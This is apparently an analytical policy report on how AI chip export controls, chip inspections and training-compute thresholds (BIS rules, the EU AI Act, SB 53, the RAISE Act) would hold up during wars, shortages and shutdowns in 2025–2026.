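The agency got in because neither Russia nor Ukraine wanted a nuclear accident, and each hoped that independent witnesses would support its account of who was shelling the plant. The team also mainly monitors safety, which threatens a host less than a search for hidden material would.

The same agency lost access in Iran. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them nine days later. Iran suspended cooperation by law in early July, and the inspectors left. They returned in August for limited work at undamaged sites, such as the power reactor at Bushehr, but could not visit the bombed enrichment plants. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, when the attacks began. It could not establish how much of this the bombs had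 buried or destroyed, or how much Iran had moved. The agency had still not verified the stockpile when the next war began at the end of February 2026.

Iran had the same kind of legal duty to admit inspectors as other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Iranian officials accused the International Atomic Energy Agency of giving the country's attackers a pretext, and an exact inventory of what had survived could have helped plan the next strike, so a host in that position is worse off if it lets inspectors in.

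American checks on exported weapons are a closer parallel to chip inspections. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme started 305 checks in over 60 countries in fiscal 2022. After the invasion of Ukraine, it suspended routine visits there and consulted the Ukrainian embassy in Washington instead. Visits resumed the following fiscal year at a limited number of sites, as security allowed, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End Use Monitoring Report*. Although Ukraine's government is friendly and depends on American weapons, the United States relied on its word for months.

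Across these cases, the host's willingness to admit inspectors predicts access better than the level of danger does. Inspectors reached a shelled power station because both armies tolerated them, but they could not visit missile bases in Russia that were not under attack. Good logistics shorten the interruption only when the host is willing.

### Data centres under attack

Data centres have already become targets. In early March 2026, during the Iran war, Amazon's cloud division told customers that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged a site in Bahrain. It reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. Amazon did not say how many machines were destroyed or identify any AI chips among them, so the strikes are evidence that data centres are vulnerable, but not that any chips went missing.

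Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. Copying data abroad is much quicker than moving servers, so an operator under attack will usually copy the data first and leave the servers idle in a damaged building. Customers would not notice if some of those servers disappeared. A regulator who relied on pings could not tell whether a chip that stopped responding had burned, been unplugged or was being smuggled to Shenzhen.

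The servers could also be moved. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so the servers for 10,000 chips would weigh around 160 tonnes and fill about a dozen lorries. An owner could have a good reason to send them to a safer country at short notice, and a smuggler could claim the same reason.

Nuclear inspectors deal with missing material by drawing up a balance, and the same method would work for chips:

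unaccounted for = opening stock + deliveries − recorded removals − verified losses − final count

Suppose a data centre had 10,000 chips before an attack. If inspectors later find 6,500 on site, confirm that 1,500 are at a second site and identify 1,200 in the wreckage, 800 are unaccounted for. Chips are easier to account for than uranium because each one has its own identity. Nuclear plants handle powders and liquids, so small measurement errors are normal, but no chips should be missing from the count if none were diverted and the destroyed ones can still be identified.

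Fire and collapsed floors can make serial numbers illegible. If the regulator presumes that the 800 chips burned, any owner in a war zone could sell some chips and report them destroyed. The temptation would be strong, since 800 B300 chips, enough for 100 servers, would fetch about $300 million at the Chinese black-market price of late November 2026. If the regulator presumes diversion, it punishes the victims of an attack for failing to sort through rubble. A fairer rule might accept a claimed loss provisionally, require the owner to keep the wreckage, and reopen the case if one of the serial numbers turned up on the black market.

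All of this depends on a reliable count of the chips that were there to begin with, which the Megaspeed case suggests is hard to get even in peacetime. After a strike, BIS would also be short of people nearby. Its regional post is in Dubai, in the same country as the two Amazon facilities that were hit.

### Are chips like missiles or reactors?

In some respects chips are much harder to inspect than missiles, bombers or reactors. New START covered hundreds of missiles and bombers, each assigned to a declared base even if it was on patrol, while a single data centre can hold 100,000 chips. Reactors do not move, but companies can legally resell their chips, so movement alone is not suspicious. These companies also owe their customers confidentiality.

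Inspections would take far fewer visits than the number of chips suggests, because most of the world's AI computing capacity is in relatively few large data centres, as Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*. There were roughly 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023. Visiting each four times a year would take 560 visits, less than a third of the checks BIS made in fiscal 2025. There are more such sites now, but many are in the United States, where officials need no foreign government's permission. The main difficulty is the chips outside large sites. Barnett warns that enough of them could support a large unmonitored training run even if most of the world's chips were easy to find.

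Inspectors can tolerate more error with chips than with warheads. One hidden warhead can destroy a city, whereas a few hundred missing chips add little to a country's capacity to train AI models. An inspection system that lost track of 1 per cent of chips for six months would fail by arms-control standards but might still be good enough to enforce export controls.

Commercial ownership can help inspectors as well as hinder them, because a company that wants more chips, repairs or insurance has reasons to admit them that a missile force lacks. Those reasons are strongest for private data centres in countries friendly to the United States. They disappear where a government has taken over a site for its armed forces, and Barnett expects that states may refuse to let any tracking scheme cover chips in sensitive military data centres.

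Barnett describes a last resort for states that do not trust remote monitoring. They could switch their chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that the chips have no power. Inspectors would learn little about the owner's secrets from idle machines, so a government that would refuse a normal inspection might accept this one. But it would have to give up the use of its chips, and few governments would do that during a war.

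## Would export licensing keep working under strain?

An export licence needs only American officials to review and agree on the application, while inspections abroad need a host government's consent. The law forbids the export until officials approve it, so a staffing crisis would delay legitimate trade long before it let China buy more chips. Politics has been the greater danger to the controls. From January 2025 to November 2026, the US government made at least nine major changes to the rules that affect AI chip exports, some of them in return for concessions from China.

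### One application, from filing to decision

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 5,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company. It applies through BIS's online system and includes the evidence the rules require for that chip. Executive Order 12981, from 1995, sets the timetable. BIS refers the application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and if they agree, it issues the decision. The timetable's later stages apply only if an agency objects and keeps appealing.

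| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check and referral | BIS | 9 days | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, State and Energy | 30 days | 39 |
| Disagreement between agencies | Chair of the Operating Committee, from the Commerce Department | 14 days | 53 |
| Appeal to assistant secretaries | Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 |
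| Appeal to the cabinet | Export Administration Review Board | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 |
| Last appeal | The President | 5 days to appeal | 90 |

The order treats an agency that does not answer within 30 days as having no objection. If illness left the Defense Department's licensing office without staff, BIS could approve sales that the office would normally oppose. But if BIS itself does not answer by the deadline, the applicant still has no licence. BIS can also suspend the time limits, for instance while an officer visits the buyer or a foreign government prepares assurances.

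### How large a backlog could BIS absorb?

BIS handled about 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023 and took an average of 38 days on each, according to figures Reuters cited in August 2025. That is about 104 applications a day, so roughly 4,000 would have been in progress at any time. Most of the applications had nothing to do with AI chips. The agency's budget, including enforcement, was about $191 million in fiscal 2025, and Congress raised it to $235 million for 2026.

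The same Reuters report found thousands of applications in limbo because of turmoil at BIS, and one official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. Thousands of pending applications would be normal, as the arithmetic above shows, but these had stopped moving even though nothing had gone wrong outside the agency. Nvidia was among the companies waiting, although the government had publicly promised it licences in July.

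Two months later, a lapse in funding shut down the government for 43 days, from 1 October to 12 November 2025. BIS largely stopped processing applications, although its enforcement agents kept working. If exporters had kept filing at the usual rate, about 4,500 applications would have piled up. If BIS could then process applications only 10 per cent faster than new ones arrived, it would need about 430 days to clear the backlog (43 ÷ 0.1). It could handle urgent cases first, but it would need staff to sort the applications.

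The controls stayed in force throughout, which is reassuring if the aim is to keep chips from China. But a stalled office also blocks sales to friendly countries that need a licence. After a few months, those countries' governments and the exporters would have good reason to press for exemptions, and hurried exemptions could do more damage to the controls than the backlog did.

New rules add to the workload. When BIS relaxed its policy on the H200 in January 2026, it expected only 100 more applications a year, less than 0.3 per cent of the usual number. It estimated the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application. That estimate covers the time companies spend on the form, but not the time officials need to check the claims about the world's spare chipmaking capacity that the new policy requires companies to make.

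### AI chip rules since January 2025

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20 needs a licence for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | The government promises licences for the H20 | Looser |
| September 2025 | The Affiliates Rule extends blacklists to subsidiaries | Tighter |
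| November 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule | Looser |
| January 2026 | BIS opens the H200 to case-by-case approval for China | Looser |
| July 2026 | The United Arab Emirates moves to a more favoured group of countries | Looser |
| November 2026 | New licences for five countries and for data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

The AI Diffusion Rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, covered chips and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of some of the most advanced systems. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply.

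A year after its May 2025 announcement, BIS had to explain in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that AI chips need a licence if the buyer has its headquarters or parent in China, even if the buyer is located elsewhere. That requirement dates from November 2023. A law firm's note, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), points out that BIS had stopped enforcing only the controls based on destination, and only for other buyers. A seller who thought the announcement had ended the whole system could have broken the law by shipping to a Chinese company's branch in Malaysia.

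The H20 changed status even faster. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the chip now needed a licence, without publishing a rule. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. In July the government promised licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. That was legally awkward, because export-control law forbids charging a fee for a licence application. The Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, so the reversal produced few sales.

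### Can anyone certify that exports cost America nothing?

In December 2025 President Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's rated processing performance. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the terms, which took effect on 15 January. Officials previously started from a presumption of refusal. They now judge each case on its merits if the chip has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, while Nvidia's B300 is well above both limits.

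The exporter has to certify, with supporting data, that:

- no customer in the United States will wait longer for an existing or new order of advanced chips;
- the exports will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make equal or better chips for American users;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American users have received;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the United States;
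- the buyer will screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.

CNAS doubts that any company could credibly make the promise about capacity. The H200 needs TSMC wafers, HBM and advanced packaging, all of which newer AI chips also need. Demand was three times what TSMC's advanced lines could make, so almost any H200 built for China would displace a chip that an American company wanted. Nvidia could make a better case for chips already in its warehouse, because selling those would use no new wafers. But American companies might have wanted those too, since rental prices for the older H100 were rising.

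As written, these conditions would help in a supply shock. Once American customers had to wait, no exporter could honestly sign the certificate, and sales to China would stop without any new decision in Washington. But that depends on officials being willing to reject a certificate whose central claim they cannot test. They can easily check the 50 per cent cap, but a shortage would not tighten it. If American users had already received 400,000 H200s, China could have 200,000, even if TSMC's output collapsed the following month.

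A closed port or airport in Taiwan or the United States could also stop the trade. The easier terms apply only to exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes that it will refuse shipments to China from anywhere else. An H200 from Taiwan must therefore go to the United States for testing, which allows the government to collect a 25 per cent tariff when it arrives, and then cross the Pacific again to reach China.

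Nvidia switched to newer chips in March, when H200 sales to China stalled. CNAS takes this as proof that exports to China compete directly with supply at home.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS's interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries* (2026) objects that BIS gives no country-specific evidence.

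Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt in all five countries, as long as the exporter reports the sales. This should spare BIS a lot of work, because American companies run much of the world's cloud computing. The exemption also gives these companies an advantage over local rivals, which have to wait for a licence.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries. These seem not to apply to the United Arab Emirates, because a few months earlier BIS (2026) had moved it from one of those groups, D:4, to a group that qualifies for more exemptions.

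The restrictions on remote access are a bigger change. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, so a Chinese company could use chips in Malaysia that it could not have bought. The new rule narrows this position without abandoning it, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It controls the chips instead of the rental service. Anyone who exports or transfers AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

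BIS defines a significant amount as more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, these chips would need about a year to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. The rule therefore does not affect small customers but covers anyone who wants to train a leading model in a reasonable time. It also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

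The limit applies to one data centre, or to several that share their work over a network. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. A Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators without triggering the requirement. The company could not easily combine these chips for one large training run, but it could use them to run finished models for its customers.

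Data centres that already provided this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The ordinary timetable for a disputed application is also 90 days, so an operator who applied on the first day might only just get an answer in time, and one who applied on 1 December might have to wait until 1 March. Another 43-day shutdown would take up almost half of the period. BIS could extend the deadline or choose not to enforce it, but operators would have little reason to apply quickly if it did so whenever it was busy.

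A crisis could also bring data centres under the rule by accident. If a Chinese customer moved its work out of a damaged data centre, as Amazon advised its customers in the Gulf to do, the new site could suddenly pass 12 million TPP and need a licence that takes weeks to get. Chips already on their way when the rule took effect have a conditional 30-day grace period, but congested ports could delay a cargo for longer.

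### How quickly can a control change?

Most American agencies have to propose a rule, invite comments and then wait before it takes effect, unless they can show good cause to skip these steps. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from all these requirements. Agencies often use interim final rules in emergencies, as Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, but BIS does not need an emergency to issue one. The public first saw the November rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

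BIS can use the exemption just as easily to loosen controls. It did so to open H200 sales to Chinese buyers, effective on the day of publication, and to suspend the Affiliates Rule on 10 November 2025. The government was still shut down on that date, so officials could lift a control on many Chinese companies while ordinary exporters waited for someone to review their applications.

Speed would be valuable in a crisis. If smugglers began moving chips through a new country, BIS could require licences for exports there within days, and it could stop a single company's exports the same afternoon by sending a letter. But companies spend years building data centres and compliance departments. If the government may withdraw a rule in six weeks, they have a reason to wait before spending money to comply.

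### What China did in return

China controls materials that American manufacturers need, including most of the world's refined rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and chipmaking equipment. It restricted exports of some of them in April 2025, during a tariff dispute, and sharply widened the restrictions in October, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

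The October measures came ten days after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its blacklists to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Those firms had been able to avoid the controls by trading through subsidiaries. The rule closed that loophole by bringing thousands of companies under the controls at once, including some that Western manufacturers depended on.

One of them was Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was already on the Entity List. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, citing the risk that Wingtech would move technology and production out of Europe. China responded on 4 October by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Guangdong, which packaged most of its products. Within weeks Honda had cut production in North America, and European carmakers were warning of stoppages.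 China began to grant exemptions in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order later that month. The chips cost cents, but carmakers could not quickly replace them, which gave China leverage over governments that had no dispute with it over AI.

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed a truce on 30 October. China suspended its October rare-earth controls and a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, about six weeks after issuing it, and reduced some tariffs.

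In November 2026 both governments renewed these suspensions, but for only two months. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the Affiliates Rule on hold until 10 January 2027. China did the same for its October rare-earth controls and for restrictions on 16 American companies and organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

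The remote-access rule appeared a week later. The next day China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. They were warm in public but did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the new curbs among the main threats to the truce.

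Five days after the meeting, China extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The suspension had been due to expire on 27 November, so China could have retaliated by letting it lapse. China may have judged that the truce was worth more than the rented chips, or it may have been holding the ban back until January, when the other suspensions also expire.

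### Do crises strengthen the controls?

CNAS expects scarcity to strengthen the case for controls. While factories cannot meet demand, every chip that goes to China is one that an American or allied company does without, so exports hurt those companies more than they would in a glut. A shortage also gives American chip buyers a commercial reason to support controls that they might otherwise ignore. The supply conditions in the H200 rule reflect this thinking, and the November rule suggests that Washington will tighten controls during a shortage even three days before a summit.

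The opposing view is that governments bargain with export controls in a crisis, and the record since 2025 supports it better. The US government let China buy the H20 and then the much stronger H200 while American companies were short of chips, and it took a share of the H20 revenue. It gave up the Affiliates Rule within weeks of China's threat to rare-earth supplies. The H200 decision shows that scarcity alone is not enough to protect the controls.

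Through all nine changes, however, the United States refused to license its best chips for China and kept the 2023 requirement for companies headquartered there. It made concessions only on weaker chips and newer rules, where it could bargain without admitting that the policy had failed.

The kind of shortage probably matters more than its severity. If the United States ran short of AI chips, its cloud companies would lobby to keep the chips in the country, and security officials would agree. If it ran short of rare earths or cheap car chips, carmakers and arms manufacturers would lobby for a deal with China, and relief from chip controls is among the concessions China most wants. A pandemic could cause both shortages at once, and it is hard to say which lobby would win.

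CNAS proposes letting HBM makers sell only to chip designers on an approved list, which would suit an overstretched licensing office. Only a handful of companies have a legitimate need for HBM that is not yet part of a finished chip, so officials could vet them all in advance and refuse everyone else by default. Customs officers would check a short list instead of judging each buyer. This would take far less work to run than the November rule, which depends on what a data centre knows about its customers.

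The proposal has drawbacks. A new chip designer would have to get onto the list before it could build anything, and in a backlog that could take months. Two of the three HBM makers are South Korean, so Washington would need Seoul's cooperation or would have to impose the rule on Korean companies over Seoul's objections. An approved list also wouldn't stop smugglers from diverting finished chips. And Washington could loosen the rule in trade negotiations. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had asked the United States to relax its existing HBM controls as part of a trade deal, because those controls hold back China's own AI chips.

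## Would compute thresholds still pick out the most capable models?

Unlike export licensing, compute thresholds do not depend on new shipments. They apply to how developers use the chips they have, so they would stay in force even if chip production stopped. During a long halt, the leading developers would probably still train the most capable models, and most of those models would still exceed the thresholds. But as training methods improved, the thresholds would become a less reliable guide to which models are most capable. After about a year, other developers could probably match a model that takes 10^26 operations today with a tenth of the compute.

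### The thresholds in December 2026

| | EU AI Act | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Extra duties for large companies | No revenue test | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
| Start | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
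| Who can change the threshold | European Commission | State legislature | State legislature |

The EU's rules for AI models became enforceable on 2 August (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before these powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

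*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who releases such a model must publish a short report on its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These developers must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

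New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, according to the law firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a covered model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

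### From a training run to a number of chips

A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before starting it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that fraction.

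Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10^26 operations (6 operations × 10^12 parameters × 1.7 × 10^13 tokens). Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed. Each chip would then perform about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. Finishing a run of 10^26 operations in that time would take about 29,000 chips, and a run of 10^25 about 2,900.

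Regulators could use the same arithmetic to check developers' figures. If they know how many chips a company has and how long it has had them, they can calculate the most compute it could have used. This check would be easier during a halt in production because nobody would be adding new chips.

Developers would also have enough chips to keep crossing the thresholds. Megaspeed alone had imported more than four times as many chips as the larger run needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs have probably already passed 10^26 operations, and that compute for the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would use 25 times as much compute after two years, and companies well behind the leaders would be crossing 10^26 too. A halt would slow or end this growth, so a fixed threshold would stay closer to the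 largest runs than it does in a boom.

### How fast does the compute for a given capability fall?

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If that compute falls by a factor of r each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^26 / r^t after t years. If r is 3, an equally capable model will take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years, which 3,200 chips could perform in 100 days. That model would be far below the American thresholds and only just above the European one.

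Threefold is close to an influential estimate from 2024, but newer ones are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models on a common scale of capability and fits a simple relationship:

capability = 0.168 × ln(training compute) + software quality

The compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year. Software quality rose by about 0.297 units a year, enough to offset a fall of 0.297 / 0.168 ≈ 1.77 in the natural logarithm of compute. Estimates for different model families ranged from no reduction in the compute needed to a fiftyfold reduction. Using only frontier models gave a central estimate of ninefold.

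Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from February 2026, reviews these and other estimates and settles on about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold. This figure is a judgement based on poor data, as the essay acknowledges. Companies rarely publish their training compute, some models do better on benchmarks than in real use, and most studies largely miss improvements made after the main training run.

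The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI identified the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far and measured how quickly that minimum fell. The weighted average was about a sixtyfold drop per year, but the median was sixteenfold.

| Annual fall | Compute to match today's 10^26 model after two years | Chips for 100 days | Time until 10^25 is enough |
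|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 7,200 | 40 months |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 10^24 | 290 | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 8 | 7 months |

The 6-fold row uses the best recent measurement, and the 10-fold row uses Epoch AI's best guess. The EU threshold would still cover the matching model after two years only if the compute needed fell by less than about 3.2-fold a year (the square root of 10). The American thresholds would not cover it in any row.

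### Would this progress slow without new chips?

There are good reasons to think compute thresholds would still pick out the most capable models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured algorithmic progress came from developers using more compute. Some algorithms are scale-dependent, meaning they save more compute in larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a new algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10^15 operations but improves it a thousandfold at 10^25. A developer already training at the larger scale would get no further gain from the algorithm until it could train bigger models.

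The main experiment behind this argument compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Two changes that help more at larger scales, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, may explain most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. If they do, a smaller developer would gain less from the same innovations than the table assumes.

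But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities improved in the year before its essay, though training compute didn't grow much. It attributes this mainly to better data, which may depend less on scale.

Research also needs chips for experiments, which account for most of AI companies' compute spending, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). During a halt, these experiments would compete with paying customers for the same chips. However, researchers would keep the chips they already had, and a shortage would give them a stronger reason to try risky ideas that might save compute.

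Progress would therefore probably slow but continue. If it slowed from tenfold to twofold a year, the EU threshold would remain useful for more than three years instead of one. The slowdown would help the American thresholds much less, because after any improvement, a model could match today's 10^26 model while using too little compute to reach them.

### Smaller models and longer thinking

A company short of chips could save compute by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that, across a broad range of tasks, distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold, but less than tenfold.

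The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several smaller ones. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, the 32-billion-parameter version 62.1 per cent and the smallest version 33.8 per cent. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1. By the formula above, training a 32-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 operations, which 22 chips can perform in a day. That figure excludes the earlier training the smaller model needs before distillation.

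California and New York count the compute used in a model's original training run and any later changes to it. Their definitions do not mention the compute that went into a more capable model whose outputs the new model learned from. The New York State Senate's original *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) did cover any model distilled from a covered one if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million, but the 2026 rewrite dropped that clause. Owners of leading models could limit distillation by keeping their best models private, but they could not undo what others had already copied.

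Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, can also make a smaller model more capable. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on this stage with a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Both state laws count reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot avoid them by shifting training to that stage. But the simple formula can underestimate the compute used, because the model also uses compute to generate attempts, including many it learns nothing from. A developer near the threshold would have some room to choose an accounting method that keeps its total below the limit.

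None of the three thresholds counts the compute used to run a finished model. Many models can solve harder problems if they work for longer, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token they read or write. A company could use 10^26 operations to run a 100-billion-parameter model, enough for 500 trillion tokens, without adding to the model's training total. A chip shortage would limit this too, since running models takes chips. Barnett notes that if a model became dangerous only with a lot of running time, it might need large clusters that officials were already monitoring.

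### Training across several sites

During a shortage or a war, a developer might not be able to find 29,000 chips in one place, but it could use ten sites with 2,900 each. In the simplest arrangement, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data and regularly combines its changes with those from the other sites.

The difficulty is moving the data between sites. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, a full set of changes to the parameters is 2 terabytes at two bytes each. Sending that at 10 gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes, which would be impractical if the sites had to combine their changes every few seconds, but tolerable if they could train separately for many hours first. Training separately for too long can make the model worse, however. Compressing the changes would also speed up the exchanges, while damaged cables would slow them down.

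A split run is still subject to the thresholds, because the laws count the total compute for a model wherever the chips are. But splitting makes a breach harder to detect, since officials would no longer have one very large cluster to look for. Officials enforcing the November 2026 export rule would have the same trouble. If a Chinese company linked 700 H200s from each of ten operators without losing speed, it could reach 10^25 operations in about six weeks.

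Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the size at which monitoring starts. Lowering that size would mean inspecting many more sites, and inspection is the task that a crisis makes hardest. Internet providers could also look for the regular, heavy traffic of a training run split across clusters, though a skilled operator might disguise it. Intelligence agencies could search for such runs directly.

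### Do developers with more compute still lead?

The best defence of thresholds is that more efficient methods help every developer. If one company has ten times as much compute as another and both improve their methods tenfold, the first keeps its tenfold advantage. Epoch AI argues that companies with more compute may benefit more, because they can run more experiments and pay for the best researchers. In 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

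Judging by test results, American companies have developed every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months (Epoch AI). The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind closed ones since January 2026 (Epoch AI). A halt in chip production would leave the leaders with most of their advantage, because they would keep the chips they already had.

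This argument works if a threshold is meant to identify the most capable models at any given time, but not if it is meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, a developer seven months behind needs only about 2.6 × 10^25 operations to match a model trained with 10^26. The EU threshold would cover that developer, but the American ones would not. California's legislators recognised this problem and wrote in the law that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose serious risks and need further legislation.

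Even a leading company's best model could fall below the American thresholds during a shortage. Chips that are training a model cannot serve customers at the same time, so the company might prefer a smaller model that costs less to run. In California the company would remain a "frontier developer" because of its earlier models, but most duties apply only to models whose own training exceeded 10^26 operations. The law encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents involving models below that threshold.

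A company without enough chips to serve customers might also keep its best model for internal use. Such a model may still fall under the EU AI Act, as Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. California requires large developers to assess the risks of using covered models internally, but they don't have to publish a report on a model until they release it.

### Spending, company size and test scores

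Legislators could base thresholds on the cost of compute instead of the number of operations. New York's original text combined the two, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, based on average cloud prices at the start of training. The larger training run above takes about 69 million chip-hours. If a chip-hour cost $2, for example, the run would cost $139 million and be covered, but at $1 it would cost $69 million and be exempt.

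In a shortage, higher prices would make a spending threshold stricter. The $5 million limit for distilled models would allow about 3.6 × 10^24 operations if renting a chip cost $2 an hour, but half as many at $4. That would partly offset efficiency gains, though only by accident, and the effect would reverse in a glut. A company that owned its chips would also have to estimate what renting them would have cost.

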